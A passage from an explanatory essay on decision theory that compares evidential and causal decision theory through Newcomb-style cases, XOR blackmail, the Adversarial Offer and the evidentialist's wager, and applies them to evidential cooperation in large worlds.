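| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "up". After tails, an evidentialist reasons that if she says "down", the predictor has almost certainly foreseen it. He will then know that the coin landed tails, and she will get 44. If she says "up", he has almost certainly foreseen that she would say "up" either way. He therefore learns nothing from her announcement and guesses at random, and she gets 34 on average. So she says "down". Over many games she averages 42, the midpoint between 40 after heads and 44 after tails.

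A causal theory that Gallow has defended leads to a different choice. It adds up what each announcement would pay under the two possible predictions. After tails, the sums are 34 + 40 = 74 for "up" and 22 + 44 = 66 for "down", so the chooser says "up" whatever the coin shows. The predictor then always has to guess at random, and her average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

Weatherson doesn't offer this as an argument against EDT. If the prize were below 60 instead of 400, the evidentialist would be richer, but neither theory's advice would change. So which theory makes its followers richer in this game depends on a number that doesn't affect the decision on which the theories disagree. Evidentialists can't coherently treat average wealth as the test in Newcomb's problem and ignore it here. Weatherson leaves open whether the complaint works for theories that assess an agent's whole policy,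 such as functional decision theory, though he thinks there are other arguments against those theories.

The complaint about riches therefore supports EDT only weakly. It does little to support CDT either, since people who follow Gallow's theory still earn less in Newcomb's problem than people who follow EDT.

### A bet on the past

Ahmed has a second case against CDT, which doesn't need a predictor. Bob has a slip of paper with a proposition P written on it and offers you two bets, with these payoffs in dollars:

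| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | 1 | −10 |

You must take one of the bets. P is the claim that the world was already in a state that would lead you to choose Bet 2.

Bet 1 pays $9 more whether P is true or false, and nothing you do now can causally affect the past, so CDT seems to recommend Bet 1. But if you take Bet 1, you should be very confident that P is false and that you have lost $1, whereas if you take Bet 2, you should be very confident that P is true and that you have won $1. Kollin, who wrote the part of *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* on CDT's faults, thinks taking Bet 1 is clearly irrational.

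This case bears directly on ECL because CDT's advice in it rests on the same principle by which CDT recommends that Ada keep her money whatever Bea does. That principle, causal dominance, is that one should choose an option that does better regardless of facts one cannot causally affect. Weatherson treats it as the defining feature of causal theories, which disagree about much else. If causal dominance fails for Bob's bets, a causalist needs some other reason to trust it in Ada's case.

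Causalists have several replies. Kollin reports that James Joyce has questioned whether the bet is a genuine decision problem. One could support this doubt by noting that someone who takes P seriously has to think of her choice as already settled by the past while she is still making it. Williamson and Sandgren, whom Kollin also cites, amend the standard theory to deal with the case. Brian Hedden goes further and distinguishes causal decision theory from a counterfactual theory, which asks what would have been true had one chosen otherwise. He prefers the counterfactual theory partly because it doesn't recommend Bet 1.

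A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* finds none of its cases against CDT persuasive. The commenter reads the slip as, in essence, "you will take Bet 2", and argues that a causalist has no reason to take Bet 1, since someone who wants this to be true can make it true by taking Bet 2. This answer doesn't work because P is about the past, and on CDT an agent can't cause the past to have been different. It would be a good answer if P were about the future.

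The reader has a better answer to Andy Egan's case of the psychopath button. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be better without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he very much wants to live. Under CDT he should arguably press it, because pressing won't turn him into a psychopath, yet once he has pressed it he will expect to die. The reader replies that a totally selfish Paul counts as a psychopath by the dictionary definition, so he knows the button would kill him, and under CDT he shouldn't press it. An altruistic Paul might press it and accept the risk. This reply doesn't cover a Paul who is unsure whether he is a psychopath, but causalists also disagree about what he should do under CDT.

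More generally, the reader thinks that thought experiments almost never provide evidence, and that clashing with some people's intuitions is not obviously a defect in a theory. This is a reasonable warning against treating any of these cases as a refutation. Because the cases against EDT also rest on intuitions, the same warning limits what a causalist can conclude from them.

### Selling boxes to a causalist

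Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, try to avoid the stalemate over Newcomb's problem with the Adversarial Offer, a case in which a causalist gives money away when he could decline to play. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75 per cent likely to be right.

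An evidentialist reasons that whichever box he buys has a 25 per cent chance of containing the $3. His expected payoff from buying is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so he buys nothing.

A causalist decides using the credences he had before taking his own choice into account. He knows that at least one box contains money. If the seller predicted that he would buy one box, the other is full, and if she predicted that he would buy neither, both are full. His credences that each box is full must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Buying that box has a causal expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

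Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier step to turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the causalist pays her $0.20. He expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have kept his $0.20 by refusing both offers, but on Monday he can't bind himself to refuse on Tuesday.

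The seller needs to predict the causalist only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict him well enough. If she is right 60 per cent of the time, she can put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. The causalist then expects to gain at least $0.125 from one of the boxes, while the seller expects him to lose $0.10. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people are somewhat predictable even when this puts them at a disadvantage, as in rock-paper-scissors, and that anyone who knows the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

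He could also toss a coin to decide which box to buy, but the seller empties both boxes if she sees him do it. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so under CDT he should not toss it, and he faces the original problem again.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT recommends buying a box. On the version of CDT he prefers, an option is rational only if it has the highest expected utility given the agent's credences at the moment of choice. A buyer who is about to take the first box should expect the second to be full, so taking the first isn't rational. Taking neither isn't rational either, because both boxes would then probably be full. The buyer should therefore stay undecided. If the seller can't predict how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than the evidentialist.

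Schwarz thinks that CDT may have no advice for a buyer who can foresee her own choice, and that someone who knows he will foolishly buy a box on Tuesday has good reason to pay on Monday to avoid doing so. This means the causalist need not defend the purchase, but leaves him without guidance in a problem where declining looks obviously sensible.

Schwarz finds another of Gallow's cases harder to dismiss. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box it predicted she would end up with, $100 in the box after that, and a debt of $100 in the third. Suppose she has picked A. If she is going to keep it, B probably contains $100 more than A. If she is going to swap, A probably contains the debt and B is probably empty, so B is again better by $100. CDT tells her to pay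 the $60 either way, and she probably ends up with an empty box and $60 less than she started with. An evidentialist keeps her first box and breaks even. Schwarz replies that the predictor has treated the causalist worse by putting the debt in the box she picks first, much as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. Even if they are right, the counterexample gives ECL little support. No option in the Adversarial Offer is best regardless of what the seller predicted, so a causalist can change how his theory handles such cases and keep the principle of causal dominance. In one approach Oesterheld and Conitzer describe, the buyer considers several probability distributions instead of one, including some on which the first box is probably empty and some on which the second is, and judges each option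 by the distribution that is worst for it. He then buys neither box but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. By the same principle, he would keep his money in Ada's dilemma.

### Hard cases for evidential decision theory

The traditional objection to EDT is the case of the smoking lesion, in which smoking is only a sign of a condition that causes cancer. Most people agree that Susan, who enjoys smoking, should smoke, since abstaining won't protect her. EDT seems to tell her to abstain.

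Suppose smoking is worth 1 to Susan and cancer is worth −100. If 20 per cent of smokers and 5 per cent of non-smokers get cancer, and she uses these figures as her credences, smoking scores 1 − 20 = −19 and abstaining scores −5. But Susan knows that she wants to smoke. Ellery Eells and Ahmed have argued that this desire, or "tickle", is already evidence that she has the condition. If the condition leads people to smoke by making them want to, then smokers and abstainers who share her desire have the same risk of cancer. If this risk is 20 per cent, smoking scores −19 and abstaining −20, so EDT recommends smoking.

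The defence works if Susan knows her desires and the condition affects her choice only through them. It could also create a problem for ECL, because an agent who knows her motives well might learn less about distant strangers from her choices.

The tickle defence doesn't help with XOR blackmail, a case that Soares and Fallenstein published in 2015. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A reliable predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or she would pay on receiving the letter. (XOR means "one or the other but not both".) She receives the letter, which explains all this.

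If she pays, she loses $1,000 but should expect the house to be sound. If she refuses, she should expect termites and a loss of $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites, and both CDT and functional decision theory recommend refusing.

Always paying loses more on average than always refusing. Suppose 1 per cent of houses have termites and the predictor never errs. Someone who always refuses gets the letter only when she has termites, and her average loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Someone who always pays has termites just as often, but in the other 99 per cent of cases she gets the letter and pays $1,000, which raises her average loss to $10,990.

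An evidentialist can answer that the homeowner already has the letter, and that among people who receive it, those who pay lose far less than those who refuse. The causalist's reply to the complaint about riches applies here too. Payers do better among recipients because the predictor writes to payers whose houses are sound and refusers whose houses are not. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* cites Ahmed (2021) for a published defence of EDT in this case.

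Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think XOR blackmail counts against EDT, but *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* offers a case they consider stronger, because it needs no exotic predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. He will see a light in each of two rounds. Each light is green with 90 per cent probability if the coin landed heads, and red with 90 per cent probability if it landed tails. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is also red. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. John sees a red light, doesn't know which round it is, and is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

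If John doesn't pay, the red light makes him 90 per cent confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, he may be in the second round, looking at a light that he rigged himself or one that followed a green light he has forgotten. His credence in torture is then between 50 and 90 per cent. EDT therefore recommends paying, because it lowers his credence in torture, although the money can't change how the coin landed. CDT and functional decision theory recommend keeping the money.

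The argument depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in, which philosophers disagree about. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on one view, which limits what such an agent can learn from seeing red "now", paying wouldn't improve the news. They also report Ahmed's reply to the broader charge that evidentialists bury their heads in the sand. He thinks the charge applies only to theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and EDT doesn't recommend that.

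EDT can also recommend paying to avoid information. Suppose an evidentialist in Newcomb's problem will learn what is in the opaque box unless she pays $1. She knows that she would take both boxes after seeing the contents, and that the predictor would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. So she pays, takes one box and probably gets the million. She would have done $1 better by refusing to pay and taking one box anyway, but she can't trust herself to do that. Her payment resembles the causalist's $0.20 payment on Monday, but Oesterheld and Conitzer think the causalist's is harder to excuse, because seeing the contents changes the evidentialist's reasons and nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

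### Whether one wrong answer is enough

One critic of the evidentialist's wager has argued on a forum that EDT deserves no credence if it clearly gives the wrong answer to even one problem, and that XOR blackmail is such a problem. If this is right, the wager fails, because high stakes make no difference when multiplied by zero credence in EDT.

In reply, a commenter pointed out that every decision theory would fail this test unless it were limited to fair problems, because someone can always invent a problem that punishes people simply for using a given theory. The critic accepted the restriction but maintained that XOR blackmail is fair. The critic also conceded that the judgement that paying is wrong is an intuition, though a very strong one.

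A theory of rational choice is meant to hold in every case, so a single real counterexample would refute it. But zero credence requires certainty that the counterexample is real. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident that EDT implies the homeowner should pay and, given that it does, 90 per cent confident that paying is wrong. She should then be at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5 per cent confident that EDT is false, which leaves it a credence of up to 14.5 per cent. The case counts heavily against EDT, but someone who gave EDT zero credence could never be persuaded by a new defence of it.

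The same test applies to CDT. If she is 90 per cent confident that CDT recommends Bet 1 and, if it does, 90 per cent confident that taking it is wrong, her credence in CDT can be at most 19 per cent. She must then give at least 66.5 per cent to other theories. Someone who followed the critic's rule and was certain of both counterexamples would have to put all her credence in those other theories.

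These other theories include functional decision theory, Hedden's counterfactual theory, updateless versions of EDT and theories that nobody has thought of yet. An updateless evidentialist refuses the blackmail because, before the letter arrived, she would have chosen a policy of refusing. She can still cooperate with distant strangers. So rejecting ordinary EDT outright doesn't remove the case for ECL. It does remove one of the clearest supports for ECL, since philosophers dispute whether functional decision theory favours cooperation even with near-copies.

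Near-certainty in CDT is also hard to defend by this standard. To be 99 per cent confident in it, a causalist can allow at most a 1 per cent chance that CDT recommends Bet 1 and that taking Bet 1 is a mistake. She might keep the chance that low if she is sure that the bet isn't a genuine decision problem, or that taking Bet 1 is right. But some philosophers who are sympathetic to causal theories have changed the standard theory to avoid that recommendation, which suggests they think the chance is much higher.

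## The argument for following evidential decision theory while unsure of it

MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruist who isn't nearly certain of CDT should usually follow EDT. They published this argument, the evidentialist's wager, in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2021. MacAskill came up with the central idea, which three of his co-authors, Oesterheld, Treutlein and Carl Shulman, had also discovered independently.

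Their main example, Moral Newcomb, replaces the money in Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure for a fatal disease. One box holds one dose. The opaque box holds ten if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and none otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. On EDT, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and taking both is worth 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.1 lives, a difference of 8.8 lives. On CDT, taking both is better by one life.

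The wager has three premises. First, the agent should give EDT some credence, because well-informed philosophers still disagree about it. Second, she should hedge, letting a theory she thinks less likely decide what she does when much more is at stake if that theory is true. Third, the existence of correlated agents raises the stakes on EDT without changing them on CDT.

It is hard to be nearly certain of CDT, which supports the first premise. Hedging is more controversial, and MacAskill and colleagues say it is an open question whether anyone ought to do it. They defend only the conditional claim that if one ought to hedge, one should generally act as EDT recommends.

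### Weighing an act under both theories

MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposed that decision theory should take account of uncertainty about decision theory itself. The simplest way to do so is to choose the act with the highest meta expected value (MEV), which is its expected value under each theory, weighted by one's credence in that theory and summed:

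MEV(A) = P(EDT) × EDT score of A + P(CDT) × CDT score of A

In the dilemma with Bea, giving is better for Ada by 1.4 on EDT and worse by 1 on CDT. If she has credence c in EDT and 1 − c in CDT, she should give when 1.4c is more than 1 − c, or when c is above about 42 per cent. In Moral Newcomb, the threshold is only about 10 per cent, even without any correlated agents, because 8.8 lives are at stake on EDT and one on CDT. In the standard Newcomb problem, it is about 0.1 per cent if each dollar is worth the same to her.

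The wager also works with any other rule under which a less credible theory determines the choice once the difference in stakes is large enough.

### Cases that favour hedging

MacAskill and colleagues' first argument for taking both theories into account uses a case they call Empty Box. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take a transparent box as well. The transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a 99 per cent reliable predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident in CDT. On CDT, her options are equally good, because the transparent box adds nothing. On EDT, taking only the opaque box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $10,000. Taking one box therefore loses her nothing if CDT is true and is worth $980,000 more in expectation if EDT is true.

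They also describe the reverse case, with $980,000 in the transparent box. Both options are then worth $990,000 on EDT, while taking both boxes is better by $980,000 on CDT. Even someone who is 90 per cent confident in EDT seems to have a good reason to take both boxes. But if she ought simply to follow the correct theory, at most one of the intuitions about the two cases can be right, because CDT permits either choice in Empty Box and EDT permits either choice in the reverse case.

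These cases support using the second theory to break a tie, but they don't show that anyone should choose an option that is worse according to the theory she thinks more likely. If someone puts a single dollar in the empty box, CDT favours taking both boxes by $1, and the argument no longer applies. MacAskill and colleagues accept that it supports only the weaker claim that uncertainty about decision theory matters in some way. They think the same of their argument that it would be reckless not to pay a few dollars to learn which theory is correct.

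To argue for hedging itself, MacAskill and colleagues rely on two cases from MacAskill's earlier work. In the first High-Stakes Predictor case, the transparent box holds a stick of gum, and the opaque box holds a million doses of the cure if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. CDT recommends taking both, which gains the gum whatever the predictor did. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because taking both is evidence that it is empty and that a million lives will be lost. Most people would presumably agree with MacAskill and colleagues that the agent should leave the gum.

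In the second case, the transparent box holds a million doses. The opaque box holds another million doses and a stick of gum if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. With a perfect predictor, EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because she then gets a million doses and the gum instead of a million doses alone. According to CDT, this choice gives up a million lives. Here the intuitive choice is to take both boxes.

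EDT recommends taking one box in both cases and CDT recommends taking two in both, so neither theory matches both intuitions. Someone who hedges between the theories gets both intuitive answers unless she is almost certain of one theory. If she faced the two problems together, she would take one box in the first and two in the second, although she knows that neither theory recommends this combination.

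### Whether the intuitions are about decision theory

A reader of *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, an early abstract of MacAskill's work, suggested a simpler explanation of the second case. The reader argued that nobody can really imagine being certain that the predictor is perfect, and that the remaining doubt is enough to make taking both boxes the better choice. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box is worth about 990,000 lives on EDT and taking both is worth about 1,010,000, so EDT gives the intuitive answer without any hedging.

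Changing the payoffs in the case can avoid this objection. If 21,000 further doses replace the gum and the predictor is still 99 per cent accurate, then on EDT one box is worth 0.99 × 1,021,000 = 1,010,790 lives, and two boxes are worth 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,021,000 = 1,010,210. EDT favours one box by 580 lives, while CDT favours two by a million. Someone who took both theories seriously would still have a strong reason to take both boxes.

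A similar doubt affects the first case. If a causalist thinks there is one chance in a million that her choice somehow affects what is in the opaque box, she has a causal reason to leave the gum, since a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million people is worth one life in expectation. She may think this without noticing, and *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two experiments that suggest many people do.

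Participants in the experiments imagined a game show on which the host offers them $1,000. A machine has already put $1,000,000 into their bank account if it predicted that they would refuse the offer. Refusing corresponds to taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In the first experiment, 84.8 per cent of 99 people refused. In the second, 66.3 per cent of 92 people accepted, although the payoffs were the same.

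The second experiment added a sentence explaining that the machine used information it had collected before the show. It also asked four comprehension questions instead of two, drawing attention to what would happen if the machine was wrong, and recruited people through a different website. The researchers think people one-box mainly because they tacitly assume that their choice causally affects where the money is. Because the researchers changed several things at once, they can't say how much each one contributed. They also excluded about 70 per cent of participants in each experiment for not following the instructions or for failing attention checks or comprehension questions, so the rest may not be typical.

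MacAskill and colleagues report that, in a study they ran with other researchers, people were more likely to one-box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT, as one would expect if people hedge. But they give this result in a single sentence, with no sample size, payoffs or percentages. Higher stakes on EDT could also make even a faint suspicion of causal influence matter more, so the result would be hard to interpret without knowing how the study dealt with that suspicion.

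Shulman had raised a related question in *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem*, a poll on the forum LessWrong. In a 2012 survey of the forum, 61.4 per cent of respondents favoured taking one box and 6.6 per cent favoured taking two. Shulman wanted to know how much of this split came from disagreement about theory and how much from the extreme payoffs in the standard problem. A commenter who had half-written a paper on the subject with MacAskill agreed that the thousandfold difference between the prizes pushes people's intuitions in one direction.

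Hedging makes surveys about Newcomb's problem harder to interpret. A hedger who is 99 per cent confident in CDT would still take one box, since she needs only about 0.1 per cent credence in EDT to do so. One-boxing therefore doesn't show that someone believes EDT. A specialist who answers that she would take both boxes might still be willing to hedge, because she may have taken the question to be about what the correct theory recommends, not how an uncertain person should act.

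Hedging can also help a causalist defend her theory. In the case of the psychopath button, most people think that Paul shouldn't press, though CDT arguably recommends pressing. If EDT is true, Paul's life is at stake, so a fairly small credence in EDT could be enough to explain why pressing seems wrong. The intuition would then not be evidence against CDT. MacAskill used this kind of reasoning in 2016 to argue for the causal approach, five years before the wager appeared in print. The two arguments are compatible, because CDT could be more likely to be true even if EDT determines most of what an altruist should do. But in the 2016 paper, MacAskill assumes that uncertainty about decision theory matters, motivates the assumption only briefly, and works out its implications.

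### Acting on one's favourite theory alone

The main alternative to hedging is My Favourite Theory, the view that one should act on the theory in which one has the highest credence. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended it for uncertainty about morality. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue against it. They think that, where possible, people should weight how strongly each theory supports an act by their credence in that theory.

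My Favourite Theory has uncomfortable results in high-stakes cases. Someone who is 51 per cent confident in CDT and 49 per cent confident in EDT would have to take the stick of gum in the first High-Stakes Predictor case, even though she thinks there is nearly an even chance that this is a terrible mistake.

What the rule recommends also depends on how she counts theories. Suppose she has 40 per cent credence in EDT and divides the other 60 per cent equally among three versions of CDT, all of which recommend taking both boxes in Moral Newcomb. If she counts the three versions as one theory, her favourite is CDT and she takes both boxes, but if she counts them separately, her favourite is EDT and she takes one. Causalists disagree enough about the details of their theory for this to be a real problem. Meta expected value avoids the problem if the three versions score the options alike, since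 three terms weighted by 0.2 add up to one term weighted by 0.6.

A defender of My Favourite Theory can reply that hedging requires comparing how much is at stake on different theories, and that there may be no fact about how those stakes compare. MacAskill and colleagues think this worry explains most of the resistance to hedging among people who agree that moral uncertainty should affect how we act. They believe they can answer it for EDT and CDT.

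The choice of rule greatly affects who should care about ECL. If My Favourite Theory is right, a person who is 60 per cent confident in CDT and 40 per cent confident in EDT has no reason to act on ECL unless her credences change. If she should hedge instead, she might have a strong reason to act on it.

### A regress of theories

Someone who is unsure which decision theory is correct may also be unsure how to choose given that uncertainty. Hedging and My Favourite Theory are rival second-order theories, and meta expected value has both causal and evidential versions. If she should take account of her uncertainty about first-order theories, she should presumably do the same for second-order theories. That requires a third-order theory, which she can also be uncertain about, and so on without end.

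The regress may be harmless for some people. Suppose an agent is 70 per cent confident in hedging and 30 per cent confident in My Favourite Theory, and the stakes on EDT are large enough for hedging to favour it. If she acts on the second-order theory she finds likelier, she hedges and therefore follows EDT. If she hedges between the two second-order theories, she probably follows EDT too.

With the credences reversed, the two approaches can lead to different acts. If she chooses the likelier second-order theory, she now follows My Favourite Theory, which means acting on CDT if that is her favourite. Hedging between the two second-order theories could still mean following EDT. To decide between these approaches, she needs a view about third-order theories, and her uncertainty about those could matter in the same way.

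In *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, MacAskill accepted that there is a regress but said he could show it wasn't vicious. The 2021 paper is more cautious. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge, mention work by Philip Trammell and Christian Tarsney on how to stop it, and assume that some solution exists. They concede that the problem would disappear only if people could be certain that the correct second-order theory favours hedging. They also concede that nobody should give My Favourite Theory zero credence.

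The philosopher Robert Nozick made a proposal that avoids the regress only for someone who is certain of it. He noticed in 1993 that judgements about Newcomb's problem depend on the stakes, and he proposed giving weight to both theories, as MacAskill does. But Nozick's weights measure how much force each theory's reasons have, whereas MacAskill's measure how likely each theory is to be true. Nozick's proposal is therefore another first-order theory, and anyone who doubts it must still decide how to act while unsure which theory is true.

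### Which "ought" is meant

A causalist could say that people ought to do whatever the correct theory recommends, even if they are unsure which theory that is, and that their uncertainty can at best excuse them for doing something else. Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden have raised objections of this kind to hedging about morality.

The usual answer for moral uncertainty distinguishes two senses of "ought". A person morally ought to do what the true moral theory requires, and she rationally ought to do what makes sense given her doubts about which theory that is. This answer seems unavailable for decision theory, because decision theories are already theories of what people rationally ought to do. Someone who hedges between decision theories would need a second rational "ought" that can conflict with the first.

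MacAskill and colleagues suggest a partial solution. A utilitarian can combine her view of what is valuable with either an evidential or a causal rule for choosing acts. She could treat the two combinations as different moral theories, as one might with risk-averse and risk-neutral utilitarianism. Her uncertainty between EDT and CDT then becomes moral uncertainty, and she can use the usual distinction. This doesn't work in every case. A selfish person who wonders how many boxes to take, for example, isn't uncertain between moral theories. But the wager is meant for morally motivated altruists, so the cases left out may not matter much.

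### One scale for both theories

The wager also requires that 8.8 lives on EDT and one life on CDT can be compared on a common scale. Such comparisons between theories are notoriously hard in ethics. Suppose someone could push one person off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five. She is torn between a theory on which only consequences matter and one that forbids using people this way. Neither theory provides a way to compare the wrong of pushing, according to the second, with the value of four extra lives, according to the first.

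MacAskill and colleagues argue that the comparison is easier for EDT and CDT because these theories disagree only about which probabilities to use, not about what is valuable. An altruist in Moral Newcomb knows how much she values a life saved and is unsure only which probability to multiply that value by, so both calculations should use the same value function. If she is also uncertain about what is valuable, she can first settle on one set of values that reflects her uncertainty and use it in both calculations.

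Some decision theorists derive an agent's values from her preferences instead of taking them as given. They rely on representation theorems, according to which anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected value with some set of probabilities and values. The difficulty is that EDT and CDT impose different conditions, and no agent can satisfy both.

MacAskill and colleagues avoid this problem by using a theorem of James Joyce's about preferences under suppositions. For instance, someone might prefer going for a walk, supposing it is sunny, to staying in with a book, supposing it rains. EDT and CDT can differ on what follows from a supposition, but they agree when the supposition is a tautology, such as "either it will rain or it won't", because supposing a tautology changes nothing. The agent's preferences under that supposition alone are enough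 to determine her values, so both theories can use the same values.

An opponent might accept all this and still complain that the method favours EDT. MacAskill and colleagues compare this complaint to one about total and average utilitarianism, which rank worlds by total and average welfare respectively. Suppose someone puts the two theories on one scale by stipulating that they give any change in welfare the same value in a world with one person. In a world of n people, giving everyone one more unit of welfare is then n times as valuable on the total view as on the average view. The total view would therefore prevail in nearly every conflict, which some philosophers consider a good reason to reject the scale.

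They reply that their own scale sometimes gives CDT the higher stakes, and illustrate this with the Evil Twin case. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and one containing $10,000 for an effective charity. A 99 per cent reliable predictor has put $20,000 for the charity in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box. Her evil twin faces the same problem with half the sums, and his decision is perfectly correlated with hers. The twin gives his winnings to an "anti-charity", where each dollar cancels out a dollar given to the charity.

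On CDT, taking both boxes is better by $10,000, since she can't affect what her twin does. On EDT, without the twin, one box would be worth $19,800 and two boxes $10,200, a difference of $9,600. But if she takes one box, she should expect her twin to do the same, and so to do $4,800 more harm than if he took two. On EDT, then, taking one box is better by $4,800, which is less than half the difference on CDT.

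Evil Twin shows that shared values don't guarantee a win for EDT, and they don't make the two theories equally influential in practice either. MacAskill and colleagues think that cases like Evil Twin are rare and that EDT usually wins because there are so many correlated agents, which is a claim about the world, not about the scale. Someone who dislikes this result could rescale the theories so that each always has the same amount at stake. But in a choice between two acts, she would then always follow whichever theory she finds more likely, so she would again take the gum at 51 per cent confidence in CDT.

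### How many correlated agents the wager needs

Suppose an altruist has 1 per cent credence in EDT and 99 per cent in CDT. If nobody else faced a problem like Moral Newcomb, then, weighted by her credences, EDT would favour taking one box by 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives and CDT would favour taking both by 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives, so she should take both. For the two to balance, the stakes on EDT would have to be 0.99 / 0.088 = 11.25 times as large, or 99 lives instead of 8.8.

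Correlated agents can make up the difference. Suppose other agents face the same problem, and her taking one box raises her credence that each of them takes one box by 1 percentage point. Each agent then adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes on EDT, while the stakes on CDT remain one life. Her options are equally good when the stakes on EDT rise by 99 − 8.8 = 90.2 lives, which takes 90.2 / 0.088 = 1,025 such agents. With any more, she should take one box.

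More generally, if her credence in EDT is c and her acausal influence on each agent is d, the number of agents at which the two options balance is:

n = ((1 − c) / (8.8 × c) − 1) / d

Rounded up to whole agents, this gives the following numbers:

| Credence in EDT | Influence of 1 percentage point on each | Influence of 0.01 percentage points on each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 228 |
| 5% | 116 | 11,591 |
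| 1% | 1,025 | 102,500 |

The calculation works only for someone who cares about strangers. If she wanted the cure only for herself, her choice would still be evidence that many other people get more doses too, but that wouldn't matter to her.

MacAskill and colleagues believe that the required numbers are small compared with the number of agents who may exist. They cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future lives of normal length. About one in ten trillion of those lives would supply 1,025 agents. They acknowledge that how many people are correlated, and how strongly, is a difficult empirical question and that reasonable people will disagree about it. The total also assumes that agents who tend to choose the opposite don't cancel out the effect, and infinite worlds add further complications.

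The number of future lives is only a rough guide, since most people will never meet a reliable predictor with a supply of medicine. To count, they would have to face other choices on which EDT and CDT disagree, and the agent's decision in Moral Newcomb would have to be evidence about what they choose. If she takes one box to hedge, the group is narrower still, because her choice is mainly evidence about other people who are unsure and might hedge too. It provides little evidence about convinced evidentialists, who would take one box anyway, or convinced causalists, who would take both. A group of 1,025 people is small enough that these restrictions may not matter, but they make it harder to say how large the stakes on EDT are.

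MacAskill and colleagues say the wager also works for functional decision theory. But the 1,025 agents are only weakly correlated with the altruist, and functional decision theory may not count such agents at all. If it doesn't, someone with 20 per cent credence in it can't simply add that to her credence in EDT when she uses the formula.

### From the wager to cooperation

In Moral Newcomb, everyone shares the goal of saving lives. ECL involves agents with different values, so an argument for following EDT is only part of an argument for ECL. *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein 2018) addresses ECL specifically, outlining three wagers in favour of the hypothesis that ECL has implications for how people should act.

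His later model of ECL can be used to show how hedging would work there. In his example, two types of agent are equally common, and each agent has one unit of resources with square-root returns. On both theories, an agent who divides her resources evenly between the two types' goals, instead of spending everything on her own, loses about 0.29 units of value in her own universe. On EDT she also gains, because her choice makes it more likely that others divide theirs. Each agent of the other type who does so adds about 0.71 units by her values, and each of her own type who does so subtracts about 0.29. As the types are equally common, she gains an average of about 0.21 for each agent who switches.

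Let n be the number of other agents, d her influence on each and c her credence in EDT. Dividing her resources then has the higher meta expected value if:

c × n × d × 0.21 > 0.29

So the product of her credence, the number of agents and her influence on each must exceed about 1.4. With a credence of 1 per cent and an influence of 1 percentage point, she needs about 14,000 agents, which is very few in a universe as large as ECL assumes. With a credence of 50 per cent and the same influence, she needs about 280. Changes in her credence therefore matter no more than proportionate changes in the number of agents or her influence on each, and she is probably far less sure of those.

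The result assumes that her choice is equally good evidence about both types of agent. If it were evidence only about agents who share her values, she would lose another 0.29 units for each one who made the same choice, and even under EDT she should keep her resources for her own goals.

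## Tiny probabilities, opposed agents and infinite worlds

The evidentialist's wager multiplies a credence in EDT by the number of correlated agents, which could be enormous. Suppose all of Bostrom's 10^16 future people faced Moral Newcomb, and the altruist had an influence of 0.01 percentage points on each. She should then take one box even if her credence in EDT were only about one in nine trillion. An argument that works at such a low credence looks suspicious, as critics have pointed out.

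### Pascal's mugging

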